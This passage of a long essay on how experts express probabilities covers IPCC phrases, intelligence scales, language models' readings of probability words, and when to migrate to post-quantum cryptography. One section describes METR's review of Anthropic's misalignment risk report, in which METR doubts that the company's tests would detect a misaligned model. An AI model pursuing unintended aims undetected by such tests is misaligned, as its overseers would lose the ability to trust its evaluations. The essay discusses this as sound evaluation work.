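| Might | 50% / 50% | 66% / 59% |
| Possibly | 50% / 50% | 53% / 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% / 70% | 49% / 55% |

Professionals agreed fairly well on what "unlikely" and "some slight chance" mean, so a shared vocabulary might work, but they disagreed about "possibly" and "serious possibility". The 50% figure for "possibly" is also misleading, because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. Someone who, like Kent, thought the word covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%.

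Later research found the same problem with "possible". *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019) describes a study in which some people took the word literally, as covering any chance at all, while others took it to mean "barely possible". In the studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people used and understood the word to mean chances between 17% and 89%. Gidney therefore had good reason to say that he meant a chance above 10%.

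### How readers interpret the climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives fixed meanings to seven phrases. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. The IPCC's reports include these definitions, but someone who reads "very unlikely" in a news story may never see them.

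In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether definitions and numerical ranges change how readers interpret probability phrases. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois thirteen sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the report's writers had intended. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one within it.

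| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median answer, no numbers in the sentence | Median answer, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the median reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three. When the sentence included a numerical range, the median answer for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which is still well outside that range.

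Awkward sentences may have caused some of this error. To get enough examples of the negative phrases, the researchers rewrote several sentences, which produced double negatives such as "it is very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue". Readers could easily lose track of which event the probability referred to. But the answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same phrase, so awkward grammar is unlikely to explain all of the error.

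The table of definitions helped readers much less than putting numbers in the sentence did. Excluding one phrase that the IPCC had not defined, 13.5% of the ranges given by readers with the table fitted the official meanings, compared with 6.1% for readers without it. If an expert defines "unlikely" on page 4 and uses it on page 60, most readers will probably rely on their own definition.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People everywhere gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Putting numbers beside the words brought answers closer to the official meanings, and for the most extreme phrases it doubled the share of answers that fitted the guidelines.

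Another option is to change definitions that readers consistently misunderstand. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a set of ranges that Budescu and his colleagues derived from how Americans use the IPCC's phrases in daily life. About 40% of British and Australian answers fitted these ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. However, people ordinarily use "very unlikely" for a wide range of chances, so a definition that follows ordinary use would no longer separate 3% from 15%. Budescu also recommends printing a range every time, and a narrower one wherever the evidence allows, which would restore the distinction.

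### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability and still lead people to different conclusions. "Unlikely" and "a small chance" could both describe Gidney's 10%, and Willems and colleagues cite a study in which people translated "low chance" and "unlikely" into similar numbers. But "a small chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality.

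The wording of a probability can lead people to think of reasons why something might happen or reasons why it won't. Teigen and Brun asked people to finish sentences. After "there is a small chance that the treatment will work, because", people tended to add a reason why it might work. After "it is unlikely that the treatment will work, because", they tended to add a reason why it wouldn't. In a 1999 experiment, participants advised a woman considering a new migraine treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would. People gave the two phrases almost the same probability, a little over 30%.

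Giving only a number doesn't make a statement neutral. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) summarises further work by Teigen and Brun in which people treated even low percentages as positive statements. "A 10% chance of a machine by 2030" therefore draws readers' attention to the possibility that the machine will exist, just as "a small chance" does.

A simple remedy is to state both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't. In a note for readers of his table, Kent explained that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against, and called it "critically important" to also put this the other way, as about one chance in four that the event will happen. An expert with Gidney's credence could give a 10% chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) and a 90% chance of none. The second figure adds no information, but it prevents the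 wording from favouring one outcome.

Another drawback of negative phrases is that people translate them into numbers less precisely than positive ones, even when the average answer is the same, according to earlier research described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). A negative phrase may be right if the main message is that people shouldn't expect the event, but it needs a number beside it.

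### "Improbable" and "can"

In most of these experiments, participants read a phrase and gave a probability. Teigen, Marie Juanchich and Petra Filkuková worked on a different method, in which participants see how often various outcomes have occurred and then choose one to complete a sentence. For example, they might see a chart of how long a brand of laptop battery lasts and then complete "it is improbable that a battery will last ... hours".

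If "improbable" meant a chance of 10% or 20%, people should have chosen a length that a few batteries in the chart had reached, but many chose one that none had reached. So people who translate "improbable" as 15% when asked for a number often use it for things that have never happened. When an expert calls a machine that nobody has built "improbable", readers may think the word describes how far the machine is beyond anything engineers have achieved, even if the expert only meant a 10% chance.

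"Can" causes the opposite problem. When people are shown a chart of battery lives and asked to complete "a battery can last ... hours", they usually pick the longest time. Yet Teigen and Filkuková found that listeners tend to believe that what "can" happen is fairly probable. A speaker may therefore choose the most extreme outcome that the evidence allows, and a listener may take it as typical. "Quantum computers could break this key in 18 minutes" can mislead in this way because it describes the best case for a machine that has not been built.

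### The event changes the meaning of the word

Readers also interpret a phrase differently depending on the event. People give "likely" a higher probability when it describes rain in Manchester in June than rain in Barcelona, because they already think of Manchester as rainy. Willems and colleagues use this example to explain why a phrase has no single meaning.

The seriousness of an event also affects how people interpret words like "possible". Ulmer and colleagues report that when two medical conditions were equally common, people thought a "possible" case of deafness was more probable than a "possible" case of insomnia. This adjustment can be reasonable because speakers hedge more when the news is serious, so a patient who suspects that a doctor is softening a diagnosis may be right to raise the estimate. But it leads to an overestimate when the speaker wasn't softening anything. If a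 cryptographer says that online banking will "possibly" collapse, and means a 2% chance, listeners may assume the word was chosen out of tact and infer a higher probability.

Translation adds to the confusion. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, asked 50 native speakers of each of five languages to colour tiles in a grid until the share of orange tiles matched a phrase. They found no clear one-to-one match between the languages. Even their word list translates "likely" as *possible* in French and *möglich* in German, which usually mean "possible". This weakens the study as a comparison of equivalent words, but translators of scientific statements face the same kind of choice. *Lost in translation?* compared readers in Britain and China and found that Chinese interpretations of the IPCC's phrases were much further from the official meanings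 and more varied. Numbers translate more reliably, and in the 2014 study they brought the readings in different languages closer together.

### Do numbers lead to better decisions?

Experts prefer to give likelihoods in words, while their listeners prefer numbers. One reason is that experts fear a number will look more exact than their evidence. Bodenberger and Thommes also mention that a vague forecast damages an expert's credibility less if it turns out wrong. Neither reason helps the listener, but we should still ask whether numbers change what listeners do.

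Bodenberger and Thommes ran an online experiment with 200 people in the UK. Each participant drew five lottery tickets, and a winning ticket paid £2. For each ticket, 51 people saw the chance of winning as a number (1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99%), while 149 saw a matching IPCC phrase, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer generated a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price, so participants did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them.

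| Chance of winning | Average payout | Average price, number | Average price, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25% | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | 198p | 173p | 163p |

People valued tickets with medium and high chances of winning less when they saw the chance as a phrase instead of a number. The gap remained, at about 23p for a 75% chance, when the researchers compared the number group only with people who had interpreted the phrases roughly as intended. The participants apparently disliked being unsure what a phrase meant, even when they guessed correctly.

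At the lower probabilities of 1% and 25%, however, the researchers found no significant difference between phrases and numbers. Both groups wanted about 75p for the 1% ticket, which paid out 2p on average, so giving the exact number did not lead people to value it as a one-in-a-hundred chance. Sellers often ask for more than they think something is worth, which may partly explain the high price. Still, Bodenberger and Thommes base their general advice to use numbers instead of words on results from the upper half of the scale. For small chances, the reason to use numbers is that people understand the estimate better, but this experiment gives no evidence that they then make better decisions.

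Numbers can also be a little vague. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people take round numbers as approximations, so "10%" suggests something near 10%, while "11%" suggests a calculation. An expert with a rough judgement can therefore say "about 10%" without claiming much precision, or give a range such as 5–15% to make the roughness explicit.

### Official scales

Several organisations have adopted fixed meanings for probability words, which Kent could not persuade his colleagues to do. The US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and British government analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick. The table gives the lower part of each scale, with Kent's for comparison.

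| Scale | Phrases for chances below 50% | Phrase for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | Almost certainly not (2–12%), probably not (20–40%) | Almost certainly not |
| ICD 203 | Remote or almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%) | Very unlikely |
| UK yardstick | Remote chance (0–5%), highly unlikely (10–20%), unlikely (25–35%), realistic possibility (40–50%) | Highly unlikely |
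| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%), very unlikely (0–10%), unlikely (0–33%) | Unlikely, on the edge of very unlikely |

Fermi's 10% would not count as "remote" on either of the intelligence scales, so official usage now matches Rabi's complaint. But 10% is "almost certainly not" on Kent's scale and only "unlikely" in Mosca and Piani's survey of quantum experts, which used that word for 5–30%. Readers therefore need to know which scale an expert is using.

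The scales also divide up probabilities differently. The American ranges meet end to end, so every probability from 1% to 99% has a phrase. The British ranges have deliberate gaps, which discourage arguments about whether something is 20% or 21% but leave no phrase for 7%. The IPCC's ranges are nested, so an event with a 0.5% chance is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely, and a reader who sees only "unlikely" can't tell whether a stronger phrase also applies.

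None of the scales is much use for very small chances. On the British yardstick, "remote chance" covers both one in twenty and one in a million. That may be fine for most intelligence work, but a physicist reviewing the safety of a collider would have to use numbers.

### Likelihood and confidence

All three modern systems separate how probable an event is from how good the evidence is. For example, 50% is a sensible estimate both for the chance that a coin will land heads and for the chance that one unknown boxer will beat another. The coin estimate rests on excellent evidence, so hardly anything learned before the toss would change it. There is almost no evidence behind the boxing estimate, so a look at the boxers' records might move it to 90%.

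*Likelihood* is the probability of an event, and *confidence* is the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. Low confidence means the estimate could soon move a long way, up or down, not that the event is less likely. An expert's 10% for a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) comes with fairly low confidence, since one good experiment might double it.

American intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their sources and reasoning. ICD 203 forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. For example, "We have low confidence that the machine will arrive by 2030" could mean that the machine probably won't arrive, or that the evidence for its arrival is poor. But when the two are in separate sentences, a journalist can quote the likelihood and leave out the confidence level.

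The IPCC bases confidence on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how consistent it is. It adds a likelihood only when it can quantify the uncertainty. The panel has used both measures for the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that warms northern Europe. In 2007 it called a large abrupt change in the circulation this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability below 10%. In 2021 it had "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The panel was more open about the evidence in 2021, but readers cannot tell from that statement whether it put the chance of collapse at 1% or 20%.

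The 2021 report also discussed what the IPCC calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which could do great harm and whose probability is low *or not well known*. Instead of giving probabilities for some of these outcomes, the report used storylines, accounts of the physical steps that would lead to them. One example is a large rise in sea level. If emissions are very high, the likely rise by 2100 is about 0.6 to 1 metre, but the panel warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough.

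This draws attention to dangers that a "likely" range would hide. But the name is unfortunate because it calls an outcome "low-likelihood" when its likelihood may be unknown. Kent would have used "unlikely" for an event known to have poor odds and "possible", with no modifier, for one whose odds are unknown.

### "Cannot be ruled out"

Scientists often use the phrase in the sea-level warning, "cannot be ruled out", but it does not express a probability. It means that the evidence is not strong enough to exclude an event. Like "might", it fits almost any probability. Its use also depends on how much proof the speaker requires. Someone who excludes anything below 1% will rule out many events that a more cautious colleague won't.

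Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, described this kind of uncertainty carefully when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include tighter security against theft of the model and measures to stop people using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the safeguards were a precaution. It had not concluded that the model was capable enough to need them but, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

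Anthropic was reporting that its tests no longer gave enough reassurance, not that the model was probably dangerous or even that the chance was 10%. In the same announcement it ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, so the phrase wasn't just a habit of caution. Readers could tell which claims the company thought it had enough evidence to make, but not how probable it considered those it neither made nor ruled out.

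In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

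A newspaper could quote either half and give the opposite impression of the other, yet they fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer gives a model a 5% chance of having some dangerous tendency, and that the developer's tests would catch it 60% of the time. A safe model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it has the tendency is

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.97 ≈ 2%.

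The reviewer can call this chance low and still say that the tests are inadequate, because most of the reassurance came from their initial estimate of 5%. If the tests caught the tendency 99% of the time, a pass would cut the chance to about 0.05%, and "ruled out" would be much easier to defend.

METR also explained that it agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their safeguards or training. This explanation is useful because it implies that the judgement may not hold for more capable models, which readers could not have inferred from "the risk is low" alone.

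### When a language model passes the message on

AI language models now summarize expert statements for many people, and may turn a number into a word or a word into a number. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a percentage for each of eleven phrases and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models' answers put the phrases in the same order as people's and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most of the models' other answers were higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and about 37% for people.

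Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), who collected human ratings for 115 expressions of uncertainty in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models treat "possible" as more confident than people do. The human average of 37% mixes people who think the word means "hardly ever" with people who think it means "about even", so it isn't a correct answer to judge the models against. But a model that converts an expert's "possible" into "a roughly 50% chance" adds a forecast the expert didn't make.

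The models' answers for "unlikely" and "improbable" were also higher than people's. The gap may be wider for negative phrases than for positive ones, but only by about two percentage points, and Petridis and colleagues call this difference suggestive. If it is real, a patient who reads a model's statement that "side effects are unlikely" will infer a somewhat lower chance than the model gives for "unlikely".

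In another test, each model received a number, chose a phrase for it, and later translated the same phrase back without seeing the number. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points, while Llama 3 8B, a small older model, was off by nearly 28. A model that answered 50% every time would have been off by only 25. Even an error of 4.5 points is large if the original number was 2%.

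Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine models turn probabilities into words. The models received simulated predictions about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants, and chose from the IPCC's seven likelihood phrases. They usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but they did not reliably give higher probabilities stronger phrases, and changing the subject could change the phrase. The scoring also penalised models that left some phrases unused, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model put two probabilities in the wrong order. Most of the nine models were small, and newer ones may well do better.

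Better models would still lose information when they replace a number with a word. "Unlikely" is a reasonable word for Gidney's 10%, but the typical participant in Bodenberger and Thommes's experiment would translate it back as 25%. An expert can't control what a summary leaves out, but putting the number in the same sentence as the word at least gives the model a number to copy.

### One vague sentence, three better ones

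Suppose that a cryptographer has written this:

> A quantum computer that breaks today's encryption is a remote possibility in the coming years, but it cannot be ruled out.

The sentence has no date, "remote" might mean anything from one in a million to Fermi's ten per cent, and the last clause would be true of almost any machine. How to repair it depends on what the cryptographer knows. If she has a probability in mind, she can give it for both outcomes:

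> I think there is about a 10% chance that by the end of 2029 someone, perhaps in secret, will have a quantum computer able to break a 2048-bit RSA key, and about a 90% chance that nobody will.

If she also wants readers to know how firm the estimate is, she can give a range and describe the evidence in a separate sentence:

> It is unlikely (5–15%) that anyone will have a quantum computer able to break a 2048-bit RSA key by the end of 2029. My evidence is limited because nobody has yet run a large error-corrected machine. A successful test with a hundred logical qubits would raise my estimate to at least 20%.

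And if she hasn't estimated the chance, she can report what the evidence leaves open without hinting at odds:

> I have not estimated the chance that anyone will have a quantum computer able to break a 2048-bit RSA key by the end of 2029. Building one would take large improvements in the number and reliability of qubits, and I know of no evidence that rules them out by then.

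## Separating the probability from the advice

Even a clearly worded probability leaves open what people should do about it. Gidney thinks a 10% chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) by 2030 is too high to accept. Matthew Green, one of the two cryptographers in the 2040 wager, would bet heavily against a CRQC by 2029 or even 2035. Yet when Valsorda argued in April 2026 for a much faster migration, Green called the analysis a good precaution. People who estimate such different odds can give the same advice because advice also depends on what a precaution costs, how well it works and how much there is to lose.

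### Valsorda's argument

Valsorda was drafting an article telling engineers to replace key exchange immediately but take their time over signatures, because the new signatures are much larger and most protocols assume small ones. He abandoned it after Google and Oratomic published their estimates. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), he admits that he doesn't understand all the physics in those papers and relies on people who do. He asks colleagues in the same position, "are you 100% sure a CRQC will NOT exist in 2030?" He writes that it would be "completely irrelevant" if the most likely outcome were no CRQC in our lifetimes, because users want much better than even odds of being secure.

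Taken literally, his question would justify preparing for anything that can't be ruled out. Nobody can be 100% sure that a meteorite won't hit a data centre next year, but companies don't build shields against meteorites. His next claim is better: he can't see how a non-expert could listen to the experts and still put the chance below 1%. Suppose a non-expert thinks there is only one chance in ten that people like Gidney are right to estimate 10%, and that otherwise a CRQC by 2030 is impossible. The non-expert should still put the chance at 0.1 × 10%, or 1%.

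More than half of the experts in Mosca and Piani's 2024 survey put the probability below 1% for the next five years, so a non-expert who says the same agrees with the majority. But the experts answered before the 2026 estimates came out, and a non-expert has no good way of knowing whether the majority is right.

Valsorda also points out that cryptographers normally insist on far better odds. A reviewer once objected, rightly in Valsorda's view, that an attack had about one chance in 537 million of succeeding after an enormous amount of computation, when the usual target is about one in 4.3 billion. Designers can often meet such a target by adding a few bits, with almost no overhead. Replacing the world's public-key encryption is very expensive, so the same standard doesn't automatically apply.

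### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability of the event, *L* the loss if it happens to someone unprepared, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the share of the loss that the precaution prevents. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected total is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is worth taking if the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

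The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. An expert on qubits can estimate *p*, but usually knows much less than a bank does about the other three quantities.

Here is an invented example with three organisations. In each case the precaution would prevent 80% of the loss.

| Organisation | Cost of precaution | Loss if unprepared | Action threshold | Act at 10%? | Act at 1%? |
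|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $8 million | $2 billion | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer | $400,000 | $10 million | 5% | Yes | No |
| Sports club | $40,000 | $100,000 | 50% | No | No |

An expert who says 10% and another who says 1% would give the bank the same advice. At 10% the precaution saves the bank $160 million on average, and at 1% it saves $16 million, which is still twice the cost. Both experts would also tell the sports club to wait. Only the retailer needs to know which of them is right, because its threshold lies between their estimates. If a third expert said 0.1%, the bank would need to know too, because at that probability the precaution would save only $1.6 million on average, less than it costs.

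The formula counts only money and treats every dollar as equally important. A loss that would bankrupt the bank is worse than its dollar amount suggests, which lowers the threshold. The threshold also depends on whose losses the formula includes. Valsorda reminds his readers that they are betting with their users' lives, and a company that counts only its own losses may find a precaution too expensive when its customers would not.

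*C* should include only the extra cost of acting now. An organisation that expects to replace its encryption at some point is choosing between paying this year and paying later, so the extra cost may be small. Legal deadlines reduce it further. An executive order in 2026 moved the US government's deadline for completing the migration from 2035 to 2030, as Otto reports. Products bought for national security systems from 1 January 2027 must also use quantum-resistant algorithms. A supplier that wants to sell these products has to migrate even if it is sure that nobody will ever build a CRQC.

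### Each precaution has its own threshold

"Migrate to post-quantum encryption" covers many separate jobs, some of them easy. In 2024 the security consultancy Latacora recommended turning on post-quantum key exchange. It repeated the advice in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), although its staff now think AI has probably found a better attack on common elliptic curves. For most web applications, turning on post-quantum key exchange means choosing a modern setting with a hosting provider. That takes so little work that almost any estimate of *p* is high enough to justify it.

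Signatures are harder to replace, and for them the odds did change Valsorda's advice. When he was planning for 2035, he thought engineers had time to redesign protocols around larger signatures. With a 2029 deadline, he wanted them to ship the larger signatures immediately, even in places designed for small ones.

In December 2026, Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advisory that someone had probably weakened 256-bit elliptic curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already called for a larger curve, P-384, or for RSA with keys of at least 3072 bits. He would therefore have expected the advisory to contain the same list with or without a new attack, which makes the list weak evidence of one. He still agreed with Valsorda that the next step was to adopt post-quantum key exchange now and start moving signatures.

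Their disagreement would matter for another of Valsorda's recommendations. He suggests moving from 256-bit curves to P-384 or RSA as a stopgap where post-quantum signatures aren't available yet. This makes sense if the smaller curves are weak, but otherwise achieves very little, since a CRQC would break P-384 and RSA as well.

### Mosca's inequality

The probability in the formula needs a horizon, and the right one depends on the user. Michele Mosca, who co-writes the survey of quantum experts, proposed a simple test. Project Eleven's *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains* states it as

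migration time + data shelf life > time to CRQC,

where shelf life means the number of years the data must stay secret. If the left side is larger, the migration should already be under way.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, its migration will take 5 years, and a CRQC arrives in 15. A record sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 25, but an attacker who stored it can read it from year 15. Even a record sent today is exposed for its last five years. To protect everything, the hospital needed to finish migrating five years ago. It should still start now, because each year of delay adds a year of exposed records.

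Nobody knows when a CRQC will arrive, so it is more useful to estimate the probability that one arrives within the time the data must stay secret plus the time migration takes. For an organisation with ten-year secrets and a five-year migration, that means fifteen years, and the average expert in Mosca and Piani's latest survey put the chance of a CRQC by then at 51–70%. A shop whose orders interest nobody after a month has to consider a period only slightly longer than its migration, so it can accept the same forecast and face a very different risk.

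In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin makes the same point with a more extreme contrast. The NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much mind if someone can read his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. The need to keep some secrets for decades also explains how Green can bet against a CRQC by 2035 and still want people to prepare. Green wrote in *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* that quantum computers could break messages sent today even if they take decades to build.

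Migration time is uncertain too, and people tend to underestimate it. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for signing the records that match internet names to addresses. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and almost seventeen years later the standards agency NIST can still find unsigned federal domains. A delay can greatly change the relevant probability. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake puts the chance of a CRQC at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2032. On his numbers, a migration that finishes in 2032 instead of 2030 faces five times the risk.

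When the danger is forgery, as it is for blockchains, it would be better to set the shelf life in the inequality at zero and count the migration as finished only when the last valuable coins have moved. An attacker gains nothing by storing a Bitcoin signature if the owner moves the coins to a safe type of address before a CRQC exists. Project Eleven, which works on quantum threats to cryptocurrency and so has a stake in the subject, instead treats the shelf life for blockchains as effectively infinite because coins never expire. That makes the left side of the inequality infinite, so it holds whether a CRQC is 5 or 500 years away and can't be used to judge urgency.

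### Narula's calculation for Bitcoin

Neha Narula, who runs the Digital Currency Initiative at MIT, took the 10% chance of a CRQC by 2030 and multiplied it by the chance that Bitcoin won't have upgraded in time. Upgrading requires a change to Bitcoin's rules and new wallet software, and owners have to move their coins. The last such rule change took three years and ten months from proposal to activation, and she guessed that Bitcoin had a 50% chance of finishing the upgrade by 2029. That gives 0.1 × 0.5, or a 5% chance that a CRQC will have broken Bitcoin in 2030.

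The multiplication is right only if the chance of a late upgrade is still 50% *in the cases where a CRQC arrives by 2030*, and those cases may be unusual. If the machine follows two years of alarming public progress, Bitcoin's developers might hurry, lowering the chance of being late to, say, 30% and the answer to 3%. If a government builds it in secret, the chance might be 80%, which gives 8%. The result can't exceed 10%, the chance that a CRQC arrives by 2030. Narula thought her 50% was very generous to Bitcoin, so she would presumably lean towards the higher end.

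She tells investors to treat the result as a minimum probability that their bitcoin will be worth nothing. This goes further than the calculation. A CRQC would break Bitcoin's signatures, but its owner might keep it hidden for a while, as she acknowledges, or the community might freeze the vulnerable coins. Valsorda expects any system in that position to have to either let attackers compromise its users or lock those users out. Either would be terrible for the price but wouldn't necessarily take it to zero.

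The 5% also covers only one way of breaking the signatures. They depend on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the size that Valsorda now suspects is weak against ordinary computers. If there is an independent 10% chance of such an attack by 2030, the chance of at least one kind of break is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. With the same 50% chance of a late upgrade, the 5% rises to 9.5%. Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026) that Bitcoin was at a two-year low when the NSA's warning appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warning caused the fall.

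Still, Narula's method has an advantage over a bare forecast because it separates what people can change from what they can't. Bitcoin's developers can't influence when a CRQC arrives, but if they cut the chance of a late upgrade from 50% to 10%, the risk falls from 5% to 1%. She puts the chance of a late upgrade for secure web connections close to zero, so the same 10% chance of a CRQC implies much less danger to the web than to Bitcoin.

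### When the precaution is itself a risk

In a discussion of Valsorda's essay that the user corbin started on the forum awful.systems, one commenter complained that the costs of migration are certain while quantum computers may never appear. The commenter did not object to cryptographers who had weighed the costs and still wanted to migrate, but wished they would write about that instead of "the 1% thing". This is a fair criticism of the 1% argument on its own, since the retailer in the table should not act at 1%. Valsorda lists many of the costs, including larger signatures and the loss of some useful techniques that have no practical post-quantum equivalent, but he never compares them with the benefits in numbers.

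New encryption may also turn out to be weak. A reader in thadt's forum thread *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines* recalled SIDH, which was designed to resist quantum computers but which researchers broke with an ordinary one. Attacks have weakened lattice schemes as well. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Bernstein describes a quantum attack on a well-known older system when it uses lattices with one common kind of added structure. Valsorda replies that the mathematics behind the new standards is older now than elliptic curve cryptography was when people first deployed it, and that the new schemes are easier to program safely.

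To include this danger in the formula, let *r* be the chance that the new scheme fails and causes the same loss *L*. The precaution is now worth taking only if *peL* > *C* + *rL*. If *r* is 2%, the bank in the table has to add $40 million to its $8 million cost, for a total of $48 million. The expected saving is still much larger, at $160 million, if the chance of a CRQC is 10%, but it is only $16 million if the chance is 1%, in which case the bank should wait. Even a small doubt about the new scheme can therefore make the bank's decision depend on which expert's estimate it uses.

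Hybrids remove most of this problem by using an old scheme and a new one together, so that if the new one fails, the user is about as safe as before. Green bets that lattices will fail before elliptic curves, but someone with that view can still recommend adding a lattice scheme. Bernstein campaigned on the cr.yp.to microblog (2026) against proposals to drop the elliptic curve half. Valsorda supports hybrids for key exchange but opposed them for most signatures in April, because agreeing on how to combine the two schemes would take up time. If he is right about 256-bit curves, the old half of many hybrids is a weaker backup than engineers assumed.

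At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, the family that includes the new standards. A panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised continuing the migration, because delay would keep people relying on systems that a quantum computer could break with far less effort. It also recommended hybrids and designs that let engineers replace a scheme quickly.

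Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations already using the new schemes to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys was more likely to expose their data than the new attack was.

Other precautions are nearly useless whatever the odds. Some organisations want to lengthen symmetric keys from 128 to 256 bits because Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, speeds up guessing. APNIC's *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026) warns against assuming that progress towards breaking RSA also threatens symmetric keys. Valsorda estimates that finding a 128-bit key within about a decade would still need a circuit of 2¹⁰⁶ operations. In the formula, *e* is therefore close to zero, which pushes the threshold above 100%. Valsorda thinks demanding longer symmetric keys does harm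 because it can slow the urgent part of the migration.

### Pascal's mugging

As the possible loss grows, the action threshold *C*/(*eL*) shrinks towards zero, so a big enough loss seems to justify any precaution. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a vast reward. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying. The mugger then raises the promised reward until, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, it is worth more than the wallet.

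One reply is that the probability should fall as the promised reward grows. A stranger is less likely to deliver a trillion dollars than a thousand, and if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This works well for money, but it is hard to prove that the probability always falls fast enough. Another reply is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it means treating some enormous losses as hardly worse than others.

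People can also ignore chances below some cut-off, such as one in a million. Most of us live this way, but it gives odd results when small risks add up. If each car journey carries a one-in-two-million chance of a serious crash, someone who ignores such chances would never wear a seat belt, even though the total risk over 40,000 journeys is about 2%. Sometimes the opposite possibility is just as likely, and the two cancel out. For example, refusing the mugger might bring a vast reward for some equally far-fetched reason. Ord and colleagues' answer about dropping a pencil works the same way.

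An expert can defend migration at a 10% or even a 1% chance without any of these replies. Those are ordinary probabilities, higher than the yearly chance of a house fire, which many people insure against, and the bank's $2 billion loss is large but finite. The comparison with the mugger becomes fair when someone argues from mere possibility. "You can't be 100% sure" applies equally to a CRQC arriving next week, and no budget could cover every danger that can't be ruled out with certainty.

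### Inflating the odds

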